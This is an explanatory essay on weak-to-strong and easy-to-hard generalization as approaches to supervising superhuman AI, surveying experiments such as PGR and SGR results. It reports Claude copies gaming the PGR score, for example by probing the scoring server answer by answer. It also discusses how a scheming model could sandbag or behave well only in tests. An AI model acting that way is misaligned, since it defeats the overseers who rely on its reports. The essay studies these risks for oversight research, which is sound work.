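| Training method | Average PGR on the original tasks | Average PGR with the verdict in the question |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | About 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
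| Confidence loss | About 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

When an added sentence let the strong model read the weak supervisor's answer, weak-to-strong generalization nearly disappeared in most cases, though the confidence loss still helped on several tasks. This test is harsher than the situation it imitates, since a future model would have to work out what a person would say. Even so, the tasks were otherwise unchanged, so the original results depended heavily on the supervisor's answers being hard to copy.

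Human supervision probably lies somewhere between the two columns, and the experiments can't show where. Burns and colleagues suggested checking with real people, for example by having third graders supervise the strongest available models and seeing whether the results are similar. The children would make human mistakes, which a language model has had much more opportunity to learn about.

### Answers already in the training data

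Pretraining leakage is easiest to see with SciQ. Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that GPT-4's pretraining data contained similar questions in some form, perhaps with answers on a forum. If so, the student has already seen people do the task well, and the weak labels only have to indicate that researchers want the same from it. A future model might instead learn through trial and error to recognize dangerous flaws in programs that no person can understand. It would have seen no examples of correct verdicts, because nobody has written any down. It may have the knowledge, but in a form that is harder to draw out.

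OpenAI's small experiment with image models avoids the leakage problem because its students saw no labelled images in pretraining, and they still recovered roughly half of the gap. Some weak-to-strong generalization is therefore possible without leakage, but the experiment doesn't show how much of GPT-4's improvement on language questions came from leakage. People also easily recognize a dog in a photograph, so the image students' knowledge was not superhuman.

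In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what pretraining contributes. They tested 154 copies of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B as students, using open models whose developers had saved copies at many points during pretraining. Each student's labels came from a model in the same family with about 1 billion parameters, and the task was to predict which chatbot replies were more helpful or less harmful.

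The earliest copies, including about the first 15 for Pythia, did not outperform their supervisor. Later copies did, and their accuracy rose with further pretraining, then levelled off and fluctuated. The best predictor of a copy's success was how well a linear probe could read the correct answer from its activations before any training on weak labels. For Pythia on the harmlessness data, probe accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation in the copies' performance.

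That close relationship is less surprising given how Yao and colleagues trained the students. They left each student's main network unchanged and trained only a linear layer on top of it, so the student could use only what that layer could read from the existing activations. The probe also measures roughly what a linear layer can read from those activations, but it uses better labels.

Yao and colleagues also analyse a simplified mathematical model of the process. The correct answer depends on one direction in a space with very many dimensions, and the student has to find that direction. The weak supervisor's own direction is partly wrong. Let d be the distance between the student's direction and the correct one. Near the correct direction, the pull that training exerts towards it satisfies

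pull ≥ μd² − φd

- μ measures how strongly correct labels would draw the student in.
- φ measures how far the supervisor's mistakes can bias each step.

The right-hand side is positive only while d is greater than φ/μ, so the proof guarantees progress only until the student gets that close. After that, the supervisor's mistakes can cancel the pull. A student that starts from a random direction makes no progress in this model, even with correct labels, because noise overwhelms the signal.

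Pretraining helps by giving the student a better starting direction. The proof guarantees success only if the student starts within a few degrees of the correct direction, although in simulations students succeeded from up to about 50 degrees away. The proof also assumes that the main pattern in the pretraining data points roughly towards the task, which is in doubt for superhuman knowledge.

The results from the saved copies fit two explanations. Pretraining may give a model general concepts, such as what makes a reply harmful, or it may show the model many human judgements of similar replies. Only general concepts could help with a task that nobody has written about. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would have to pretrain the model again without the relevant judgements in the data.

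### Mistakes that both models make

A student model can correct its supervisor's mistakes only where it would not make the same ones. If both models have learned the same misconception, the weak label matches the student's answer, and training reinforces the misconception.

OpenAI's supervisors and students shared an architecture and a pretraining dataset, so they may have had more mistakes in common than two unrelated models would. The effect also appeared in EleutherAI's replication, where a Qwen model supervised a Llama model from a different developer, so it does not require a shared training history. But EleutherAI did not compare related and unrelated pairs, so its experiment can't show whether the relationship matters.

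There is some evidence that such overlap grows with capability. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, grouped models by capability and measured how similar the models in each group were on two sets of difficult questions. On both sets, the more capable groups were more similar, even though the models came from different families and varied in size. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, the trend was not due to any one subject.

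These comparisons used models of roughly equal ability. A weak-to-strong experiment depends on a large gap in ability, so the finding does not carry over directly. The finding matters more for plans in which each generation of models supervises the next. If capable models increasingly fail on the same questions, the supervisor's labels will be wrong where the student most needs correcting.

### How much do the weak labels contribute?

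If the student already has the knowledge, the weak labels may hardly be necessary. Anthropic's project in which copies of Claude raised PGR to 0.97 offers some evidence of this. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues say they chose data that a model could not solve just by recalling its pretraining text, which guards against the simplest form of leakage.

One of Claude's methods, with a PGR of 0.93, shows how little the weak labels may contribute. It first uses a probe to find, without any labels, a direction in the strong model's activations that separates better replies from worse ones. Burns had worked on this kind of search before he joined the OpenAI project. The probe doesn't identify which end of the direction means "better", so the method picks the end that agrees with most of the weak labels. It then trains the student for one pass on the weak labels, giving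 more weight to examples where the probe and the label agree.

After that, the method doesn't use the labels. It makes small random changes to the student and favours those that make its answers more confident and more consistent when the two replies are swapped. Finally, it combines 16 students trained this way.

The weak supervisor contributes something, since without it the method could rank the worse replies higher. But much of what the method does is find a judgement that the strong model can already make. A high PGR here is therefore better evidence of what a 4-billion-parameter model has already learned about chat replies than of the power of weak supervision.

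Such methods depend on the model having a clear view of its own. Anthropic tested Claude's two leading methods on other tasks without changing their design. The better one reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code, where the student's unaided judgements were much poorer.

The same weakness appeared in a trial on Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic product. The method used there starts from the strong model's preferences and treats the weak labels as noisy evidence about them. It improved the score by half a point, which was within the range of chance. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that the model's preferences between replies were too faint to correct many labels, and they suspect they asked for those preferences too crudely. Anthropic's summary calls this the most effective method, but according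 to the technical post it had scored 0.78, so the trial did not test the method that reached 0.97.

The project also exposed a weakness in PGR as a target. The measure rewards correct answers no matter how the student reached them, and the copies of Claude found several ways that had nothing to do with supervision:

- On mathematics, one copy noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct.
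- On code, copies ran the programs to see whether they worked. They also sorted programs by which model had written them, because some models were right more often than others.
- Because the scoring server accepted unlimited attempts, a copy could change a single answer, see whether PGR went up or down, and so learn the correct label.

Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. None of the researchers had predicted the tricks, and limiting the number of attempts prevented them only when the limit was very strict, around ten attempts over hundreds of hours. In these experiments, people could see that a student had learned to rely on an accidental feature of the data only because they could inspect the tasks. A team supervising a superhuman model might have no way to notice this.

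### What OpenAI hoped to do with the method

Burns and colleagues hoped that weak-to-strong training would help align the automated researcher their team planned to build. People would use weak supervision to get such a model to answer questions such as whether a statement is true, whether code has a backdoor, or whether an AI system's behaviour endangers anyone.

In the best case, the resulting judge would be reliable enough for developers to use as a reward model when training other systems. Otherwise, people could ask it questions one at a time and use its answers to look for a better solution.

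Using the judge as a reward model is much more demanding. Training pushes a system toward whatever answers score highly, including those the judge wrongly approves of, so a judge that is right 95% of the time on ordinary examples may still be easy to exploit. Burns and colleagues listed this among the problems for future work.

The plan also assumes that important concepts, such as honesty, come naturally to the model, and that moderately superhuman models will exist for long enough to help before much more capable ones arrive. Burns and colleagues say these assumptions may not hold by default.

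### A student that hides its ability

One of their assumptions deals with the most serious objection to the analogy, which is that the students in these experiments had no reason to do badly. If a student failed to use its knowledge, the cause was a misleading label or a poor training method. A future model with aims of its own might recognize that people can't check its answers on some task and deliberately give worse or misleading ones. PGR measured on tasks that people can check would not reveal this. Cotra had similarly conceded that sandwiching could miss a model that behaves well only in training.

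The weak-to-strong design also leaves out conflicting aims. The small model mislabels examples because its ability is limited, and neither model gains anything when the other is wrong. Debate experiments include some conflict, since they assign someone to defend the wrong answer.

Burns and colleagues reply by assuming that a model fresh from pretraining will be highly intelligent but have no long-term goals, and so no motive to deceive. They want to draw out its knowledge at that stage, then use it to build an aligned system that can act on its own. This assumption makes leaving out conflict a reasonable simplification for the models they tested, which had learned only to predict text. The assumption is less reassuring for a model that acquires superhuman skills through extensive reinforcement learning, which they mention as one way such skills might arise. Such training rewards a model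 for achieving results, so researchers would have more reason to worry about its goals before they began to draw out its knowledge.

In the December 2023 post *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization: Compatible approaches to the same problem*, Ansh proposed addressing the objection with two separate tests. One is a sandwiching experiment that assumes the models are not working against their overseers. Weak-to-strong experiments already fit this description.

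The other test assumes that the strongest model works against the training method as effectively as it can. One team designs the method, and an opposing team prepares copies of the model meant to undermine it. The designers have to show that their method still works on these copies.

Ansh acknowledges that this test may be unfair to weak-to-strong methods. Some of them analyse a model's internals, so the opposing team would need permission to alter those directly, which a real deceptive model probably couldn't do to the same degree. A method could therefore fail the test and still be useful. But Ansh also says it is unclear how anyone could become confident that weak-to-strong methods work on a scheming model.

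A commenter on the post was more pessimistic and expected that no weak-to-strong method could do well on the adversarial test. The commenter thought some scalable oversight methods probably could, which would make them more dependable against a model that subverts its supervision whenever it thinks nobody can tell. The reason for the difference is that a critique or an opposing debater can give the supervisor new evidence about a particular answer, while weak-to-strong training relies on the student to generalize as intended.

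### Combining the two approaches

This comparison treats weak-to-strong generalization as a method. The forum post *Is weak to strong generalization an alignment technique*, a response to Ansh's definitions, suggests that it could equally be a model of the oversight problem, in which researchers can develop and compare methods of any kind. Burns and colleagues treat it as both, because they propose training techniques and also say that researchers can use their set-up to compare scalable oversight with generalization.

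The missing features matter more if the experiment is meant to model the problem, because it is misleading to the extent that real supervisors and students differ from the ones in it. If weak-to-strong training is meant as a method, it only has to add something to whatever else developers are doing, and they can use other checks where it is weak.

Ansh gives two examples of combined methods. In one, a human rater reads a model's critiques of two answers, compares the answers, and records how confident they are in the comparison. A reward model then learns either from only the confident comparisons, or from all of them with an added incentive to make confident predictions. In the other, a person splits a task among copies of a weaker model, and a stronger model learns from the combined result. The researchers add noise to the labels in the hope that the stronger model will learn the task rather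 than learn to imitate the person and the weaker models.

Jan Leike gave a longer list of ways to combine the two that month in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*. People could break a task into pieces too small to divide further, and a reward model trained with weak-to-strong methods would judge the pieces. Developers could also use oversight where people can follow the work, and rely on generalization where people can't, where checking an answer is no easier than producing it, or where labels are scarce. Oversight could also come after generalization. A reward model trained on weak labels would guide the main model, and people with AI assistance would then look for problems in the main model's behaviour.

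Many of these combinations need a reward model that can withstand optimization, and Leike noted that his team had not yet studied this.

Leike also hoped that several imperfect checks would together make deception difficult. A model's answers should agree with its answers to the same question in other words, with its behaviour on parts of the task, with what researchers find inside it, and with the answers of copies trained on human labels. A model that passed every check would be either truthful or an "incredibly consistent liar". Each new check makes lying successfully harder, and Leike wanted enough checks that the best existing models couldn't do it. The argument is stronger when the checks are independent. Copies of one model may share the same mistakes, in which case their agreement would be little evidence that the answers are true.

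Leike was aiming at models with up to about 10,000 times the effective pretraining compute of a human-level model. He placed superintelligence, which was not his target, at more than 10 billion times. He thought plain weak-to-strong training might cover a factor of 10. Another factor of 10 to 100 could come from people's ability to judge better work than they can produce. That would leave a factor of about 10 to 100 for scalable oversight or other techniques.

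He had some evidence for the middle figure from OpenAI's earlier work on following instructions, in which contractors could evaluate answers from models with 100 to 1,000 times the compute of models whose answers they could match. He called the overall target a rough guess with large error bars. Models also have uneven skills, so a model that beat human researchers at every relevant task might be better at some of them by more than the target allows.

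Ansh suggested avoiding part of the problem by choosing different training tasks. Subjects that people can check are not always easier than the ones they can't. Designing secure cryptography, for example, may be as hard as alignment research, but people have made more progress on it and can supply reliable labels. Developers could train a model on such work and hope that its good behaviour carries over to alignment research. Ansh expected this generalization between subjects to be easier than generalizing from weak labels to superhuman performance. Researchers could also run sandwiching tests in these subjects on the exact model they planned to use. But a scheming model could probably tell these subjects apart from the ones where nobody can check its work, and behave well only in the tests.

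## How does easy-to-hard generalization change the test?

A supervisor who can't judge hard problems may still be reliable on easy ones. Weak-to-strong experiments don't use this reliability, because the small model labels every training example, including those far beyond its ability. Researchers who study easy-to-hard generalization train the model only on easy problems with correct labels, then test whether it performs well on hard problems whose answers they have held back.

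Suppose a model is learning to judge whether mathematical claims are true. The table shows how each design might label the same ten claims.

| Claim | Correct verdict | Weak supervisor's label | Easy-to-hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 7 × 8 = 56 | True | True | True |
| 2. 15% of 200 is 35 | False | False | False |
| 3. The average of 4 and 10 is 7 | True | True | True |
| 4. 3/4 is larger than 2/3 | True | False | True |
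| 5. If 2x = 10, then x = 8 | False | False | False |
| 6. The angles of a triangle add up to 180° | True | True | True |
| 7. 1,001 is a prime number | False | True | – |
| 8. Dividing 1,024 by 11 leaves a remainder of 1 | True | True | – |
| 9. A regular polygon with angles of 156° has 15 sides | True | False | – |
| 10. Among 23 people, a shared birthday is less likely than not | False | False | – |

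The weak supervisor labels all ten claims and gets three wrong. In the easy-to-hard design, the model receives only six labels, but they are all correct.

A student trained on the weak labels may learn the supervisor's mistakes. The easy labels contain no mistakes, but they don't show the model how to judge the last four claims. The model could match all six labels by learning to accept whatever sounds familiar.

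The design also assumes that supervisors know which problems are easy for them. Claim 7 can seem easy to judge to someone who has checked only that 1,001 isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The participants in the 2022 sandwiching experiment were overconfident even about the answers they were most sure of. Supervisors like these would include some wrong labels, and the experiment would partly become a weak-to-strong one again.

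### Larger puzzles than in training

The idea of easy-to-hard generalization began outside research on oversight. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) studied whether a neural network could learn a method for solving puzzles that would also work on larger ones. A person who can solve small mazes can solve a big one by searching the same way for longer. An ordinary network can't do this, because it passes every input through a fixed number of layers. The researchers therefore used recurrent networks, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly, and ran more repetitions on harder puzzles.

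One task was to read a string of ones and zeros and report, at each position, whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. Networks trained on 32-digit strings got only 25% to 35% of 40-digit strings right with about ten repetitions, but could get over 90% right with more. Ordinary networks never got above 53%, even with hundreds of layers.

Other networks were trained on 9-by-9 mazes and tested on 13-by-13 mazes. They solved about half of the larger mazes with the 20 repetitions used in training, and more than 70% with five extra repetitions. In the third task, networks were trained on chess puzzles with a difficulty rating below 1,385 and tested on harder ones. Extra repetitions brought only modest gains in chess.

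Schwarzschild and colleagues did not claim to have settled whether networks can learn algorithms. They also doubted their measure of difficulty for chess, since a puzzle's rating depends on how often players fail to solve it, which may be a poor measure of how much computation solving it takes.

These networks started with no knowledge of the puzzles, so the easy examples taught them everything they could do rather than eliciting abilities they already had. Researchers are still working on this kind of training. *DART* (2026) also trains recurrent networks on easy logical problems, and identifies the severe imbalance between valid and invalid solutions as a main obstacle to solving harder ones.

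### Chess puzzles for GPT-4's relatives

OpenAI's weak-to-strong paper has an appendix on the variant in which researchers supervise only easy examples. Burns and colleagues tested it on chess puzzles collected by Schwarzschild's team. They fine-tuned models on puzzles up to a chosen rating, then measured how many the models solved in the whole test set and among those rated 2,000 or more. They give examples of an easy puzzle, rated 695, and a hard one, rated 2,253.

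The models performed well even after training only on puzzles rated 800 or lower, but they could already solve many puzzles without fine-tuning. Compared with that baseline, training on easy puzzles raised the average score across the whole test set but did not improve performance on the hard puzzles.

The experiment would have looked like a success without the baseline. A model can solve hard problems after training on easy ones even if the training didn't improve it, so an easy-to-hard study has to report how well the model did on hard problems before training.

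### Ten easy examples

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, built this baseline into their measure of success. They called it the supervision gap recovered (SGR):

SGR = (easy − unsupervised) / (hard − unsupervised)

All three terms are scores on hard test questions. "Easy" and "hard" are the model's scores after training on easy or hard examples, and "unsupervised" is its score without either kind of training. If the model scores 50% unsupervised, 60% after hard training and 58% after easy training, the SGR is 0.8.

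The SGR formula resembles performance gap recovered (PGR), but its baseline is the untrained model's score instead of a weaker model's. SGR therefore excludes what the model could do before training.

Hase and colleagues used four sets of questions: ARC (school science), high school and college questions in five subjects from MMLU, StrategyQA (yes-or-no trivia that requires combining facts) and GSM8k (arithmetic word problems). They measured difficulty in seven ways. Six measures came from people or from the text: school grade, expert rating, the kind of thinking required, the number of reasoning steps, and the lengths of the question and answer. The seventh was how badly several smaller models did on the question. The measures often disagreed about which questions were hardest, but whichever one was used, the main model usually scored lower on harder questions.

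That model was Llama-2-70b, an open model from Meta. In the main experiment, the researchers put eight or ten solved examples in its prompt without changing the model. The table gives the results on hard test questions, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Questions | Easy examples | Hard test questions | SGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, by school grade | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 | 0.96 ± 0.10 |
| ARC, by expert rating | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0.98 ± 0.36 |
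| ARC, by kind of thinking | Remembering, understanding | Analysing, evaluating | 1.00 ± 0.20 |
| MMLU | High school | College | 0.97 ± 0.59 |
| StrategyQA | 1–2 steps | 4–5 steps | 0.72 ± 0.93 |
| GSM8k | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps | 0.79 ± 0.60 |

If the estimates are right, easy examples were therefore at least 70% as useful as hard ones in every row, but some of the estimates are very uncertain. Hase and colleagues describe the results as statistically significant, but the p-values for MMLU and StrategyQA are both 0.079, above the usual 0.05 threshold, and the interval for StrategyQA includes zero. The evidence for ARC is much stronger.

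SGR on the MMLU questions stayed near 1 for models from 7 to 70 billion parameters, but it fell when the jump in difficulty was larger. On college science questions, the model recovered 74% of the gap with eighth-grade examples and still recovered 57% with third-grade examples.

### When easy labels are the better buy

Hase and colleagues also argue that developers might prefer easy data even when they could get hard data. Hard questions take more expertise and time to label, and people mislabel more of them. The researchers tested each disadvantage separately by training a simple classifier on the model's activations.

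They first assumed that a hard example costs twice as much as an easy one, so the same budget buys 40 easy examples or 20 hard ones. Under that assumption, easy data gave better results on hard questions more often than not. The 2:1 ratio came from the MMLU questions, of which 1,143 were at high school level and 603 at college level. That is a weak basis for estimating cost, because the number of questions in a collection depends on more than what each one cost to write.

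The second test was based on the assumption that hard labels are wrong twice as often as easy ones. On the MMLU questions, easy data was the better choice once 10% of easy labels and 20% of hard labels were wrong. Error rates that high are plausible for specialized subjects, because experts score at most about 72% on the graduate-level science questions in GPQA.

### How much training did the model need?

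Ten examples are too few to teach a model college physics, and Hase and colleagues conclude that the examples elicit knowledge it already has. They suggest that easy examples do this about as well as hard ones.

The results before and after training support this reading. These figures are for all difficulty levels together, with randomly chosen examples in the prompt:

| Questions | No examples | Eight or ten examples |
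|---|---|---|
| ARC | 85.9% | 91.8% |
| MMLU | 48.3% | 56.8% |
| StrategyQA | 62.4% | 72.9% |
| GSM8k | 4.8% | 56.2% |

On ARC, examples improve performance by only about six percentage points, so an SGR close to 1 means that easy examples provide nearly all of a small improvement. The benefit on GSM8k is much larger, but a model that goes from 5% to 56% when given eight solved problems could evidently do most of that arithmetic already.

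A small difference in results between training on easy and hard examples may therefore show only that the model needed little training of either kind. This is encouraging if the model already has the knowledge and fails to apply it, but it gives much less reason to expect that easy examples would help a model do something it can't yet do.

The examples might have helped only by showing the model what an answer should look like. To check this, the researchers wrote trivial questions in the same format as MMLU and StrategyQA. The best prompt with real questions beat the other prompts by a statistically significant margin in three of four comparisons, so format was probably not the whole explanation.

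Hase and colleagues also acknowledge that they could test only questions people had reliably answered, so their findings may not extend to unsolved scientific questions. In addition, they could not rule out that the test questions were in the models' pretraining data. Another model they tried, Qwen-72B, appeared to have been trained on StrategyQA data. They recommend repeating the experiments with private questions or ones written after the models' training data ends.

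### Scoring solutions to harder problems

On harder problems, a model that checks solutions may still do well when a model that writes them struggles. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, with support from OpenAI's grant programme. They used MATH, a set of competition problems in five difficulty levels. The training data included solutions for levels 1 to 3 but only the questions for levels 4 and 5.

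The researchers trained one model to write solutions and another, called an evaluator, to score them. Some evaluators learned to judge whether a whole solution was correct, some to judge each step, and some to do both. The simplest way to use an evaluator is to have the first model write many solutions to the same problem. Majority voting picks the most common final answer, while weighted voting counts each solution in proportion to its evaluator score.

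In one level 5 problem, a robot travels one kilometre in 2.5 hours and takes 90 seconds to go down a hallway at the same speed, and the model has to find the hallway's length. The robot covers 400 metres an hour, so the answer is 10 metres. Of the model's solutions, 139 gave 36 metres and 99 gave 10. The wrong solutions divided kilometres by hours and metres by seconds as if the units matched. The evaluator gave such solutions low scores, so 36 got a total weight of 11.3 and 10 got 23.7. Weighted voting therefore chose the right answer, although more solutions had given the wrong one.

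Sun and colleagues had two reasons to expect evaluation to carry over to harder problems better than generation would. Checking work is often easier than producing it, and people can break a long solution into steps. A harder problem may need more steps, or a cleverer choice of steps, but the evaluator does not have to choose them. Checking that a solution converts hours into seconds correctly is no harder in a level 5 problem than in a level 2 problem.

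Consistent with this explanation, evaluators trained only on whether the final answer was right agreed more closely with step-by-step judgements than with the final-answer labels. They apparently learned to recognize sound reasoning instead of working out the answer themselves.

Evaluators helped most on algebra and precalculus and least on counting and probability. Sun and colleagues don't explain why. One possible reason is that in counting problems, the decisive mistake is often counting the wrong set of things at the start, and every later step can still look correct.

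### What the evaluators added

Weighted voting beat majority voting at every level of difficulty, and by more on hard problems. Over all five levels combined, the best result came from a model with 34 billion parameters, which answered 52.5% of the test problems correctly when an evaluator weighted 1,024 solutions to each. Majority voting among 256 solutions scored 46.0%.

The method also worked for programming. When an evaluator trained on introductory problems picked the best of 16 programs, the share of fully correct programs for harder, interview-style problems rose from 3.3% to 10.7%. For competition problems, the number rose from 0 to 3 out of 100.

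Sun and colleagues then used evaluators as reward models in reinforcement learning to improve the model itself. This is the more ambitious use, because it could produce a better model from questions nobody can answer. The table gives the scores of their 7-billion-parameter model when it writes one solution per problem.

| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating easy solutions | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
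| Imitating solutions from all levels | 51.7% | 13.7% | 31.4% |
| Reinforcement on easy problems, using correct answers | 50.8% | 15.3% | 32.2% |
| Reinforcement on easy problems, with an evaluator as well | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
| Reinforcement on all problems, with an evaluator scoring the hard ones | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |

The paper's main result is 34.0% accuracy on 500 test problems, slightly above the 33.0% of the best earlier model, whose developers had used correct answers from all difficulty levels. Nearly all of the improvement over imitation is on the easy problems. On the hard problems, which number about 260, accuracy rose from 14.9% to 16.0%, so the model solved roughly three more.

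The last two rows are also identical, although they come from different training algorithms. In this experiment, the model did equally well on hard problems whether it practised only on easy ones or had an evaluator score its attempts at hard ones. With a different set of training solutions, practice on all problems raised the hard score from 12.2% to 14.9%, a gain of about seven problems. The evidence for using evaluators on hard problems therefore comes mainly from choosing between solutions, and much less from training.

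Training on every level did not set a clear upper limit either. The model in the second row scored lower on hard problems than the model in the first, even though its training included them. Sun and colleagues decided against a measure like PGR or SGR for this reason.

Sun and colleagues used example solutions written by GPT-4 and ChatGPT as stand-ins for people, so the supervision was less human than the description suggests. They also chose when to stop the reinforcement learning by checking accuracy on 500 problems from all five levels, which a supervisor with only easy answers could not have done. The answers to hard problems therefore influenced the final model. They mention the limited range of models, datasets and reasoning tasks, and say that the method's robustness needs more study.

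### Rules that fit the easy examples

High scores on hard problems don't show which rule a model has learned. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, published a month before OpenAI's study. They trained reward models to choose which of two responses follows an instruction better, then tested them on instructions of a different kind. They wanted to build a collection of tests that would stand in for domains where nobody can measure success, much as engineers test aircraft parts in a wind tunnel.

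Six of the collection's 69 pairs of training and test data go from easy examples to hard ones. Training and test data also seem very different in many of the other pairs, yet the models often did well on the test data. For example, a 30-billion-parameter model trained to judge programming answers was right on 84% of questions about American history. That result alone might suggest that the model had learned what following an instruction means.

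Other tests were designed to separate that rule from similar ones. In a simplified example, the instruction is to name an animal that barks and not to answer in capital letters, even though answering in capitals would earn $100. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often preferred the response in capitals. They also favoured responses that repeated common human misconceptions.

Clymer and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to prefer the sort of response a person on the internet might write. Ordinary good answers look like that too, so neither the training examples nor most of the hard questions could distinguish this preference from a preference for good answers. The researchers also tried a crude rule that picks the response to which the untrained model assigns a higher probability. The trained model made the same choice as this rule on 70% of the test examples and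 the correct choice on only 66%.

Larger models did better on the ordinary jumps, including those from easy to hard, but showed no average improvement on the tests designed to expose a wrong rule. Clymer and colleagues put 15 of the most difficult tests into a benchmark called GENIES. These include two of the easy-to-hard pairs, one on general instructions and one on programming. The best of seven training methods did about as well as guessing, or worse, on six of the 15.

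Clymer and colleagues measured only average accuracy. They note that an easy-to-hard evaluator used to train a model, as in Sun and colleagues' work, would have to work in the worst case, because the model may learn to exploit its weaknesses. They also point out that a model could do well on all of their tests by imitating human judgement, so a method that improves these scores might not help with superhuman tasks.

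### How hard are the hard problems?

In all of these studies, somebody knows the answers to the hard problems. A college physics question is hard for a third-grader, but the method for solving it is in textbooks, so pretraining leakage is as much of a concern here as in weak-to-strong experiments.

The studies also disagree about what makes a problem hard. People's difficulties determine which labels exist, but the model's own difficulties may determine how far it has to generalize. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used only the second kind. They collected the results of more than 4,000 language models on each of six question sets and estimated difficulty as educational testers do for students:

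P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here, θ is a model's ability and β is the difficulty of the question. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one whose ability is one point above it has about a 73% chance. The method finds the values of θ and β that best fit all the results.

The researchers sorted each set of questions into ten groups by difficulty, trained seven models on one group at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty and less as the difference in difficulty grew. Sometimes a model did worse than before training. Training on either the easiest or the hardest questions did not produce consistent improvement across the whole range.

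These results are much less encouraging than those of Hase and colleagues, but the two studies are hard to compare. Kordi and colleagues started with models that developers had already trained to follow instructions, so there was less left to elicit. Their smallest groups had only about 75 questions. The hardest group may also contain questions with wrong answer keys, since nearly every model would appear to fail those. However, both studies find that a larger jump in difficulty weakens the effect.

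Human and model difficulty were only weakly related. The strongest correlation was 0.56, between model difficulty and answer length in MATH. In the same dataset, the number of reasoning steps had a correlation of −0.08 with model difficulty. Questions that people consider easy were spread fairly evenly over the ten groups.

That could help explain the earlier success. A training set that people find easy would include many questions that models find hard, so the model would not have to generalize as far. This could also help supervisors in practice, because they can only label what they find easy. But the pattern comes from questions that people can answer, and it may not hold for problems beyond human ability.

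Other researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about whether to train on easy or hard examples. According to Kordi and colleagues, a 2025 study by Pikus and colleagues found that reinforcement learning worked best on the hardest examples. In one of Sun and colleagues' experiments, however, a model scored 14.1% on hard problems after training only on easy ones, but 9.2% after training only on hard ones. This may be because a model learns from reward only when it sometimes succeeds, and theirs rarely solved a hard problem. A stronger model would solve them more often.

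More recent evidence suggests that difficulty may not be the largest obstacle. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that Qwen models trained on simpler versions of a task improved on more complex ones with every training method except plain fine-tuning on examples. When the procedure stayed the same but the representation of the problem changed, the benefit was close to zero or negative. Problems that people can't check may differ from the easy ones in both difficulty and representation.
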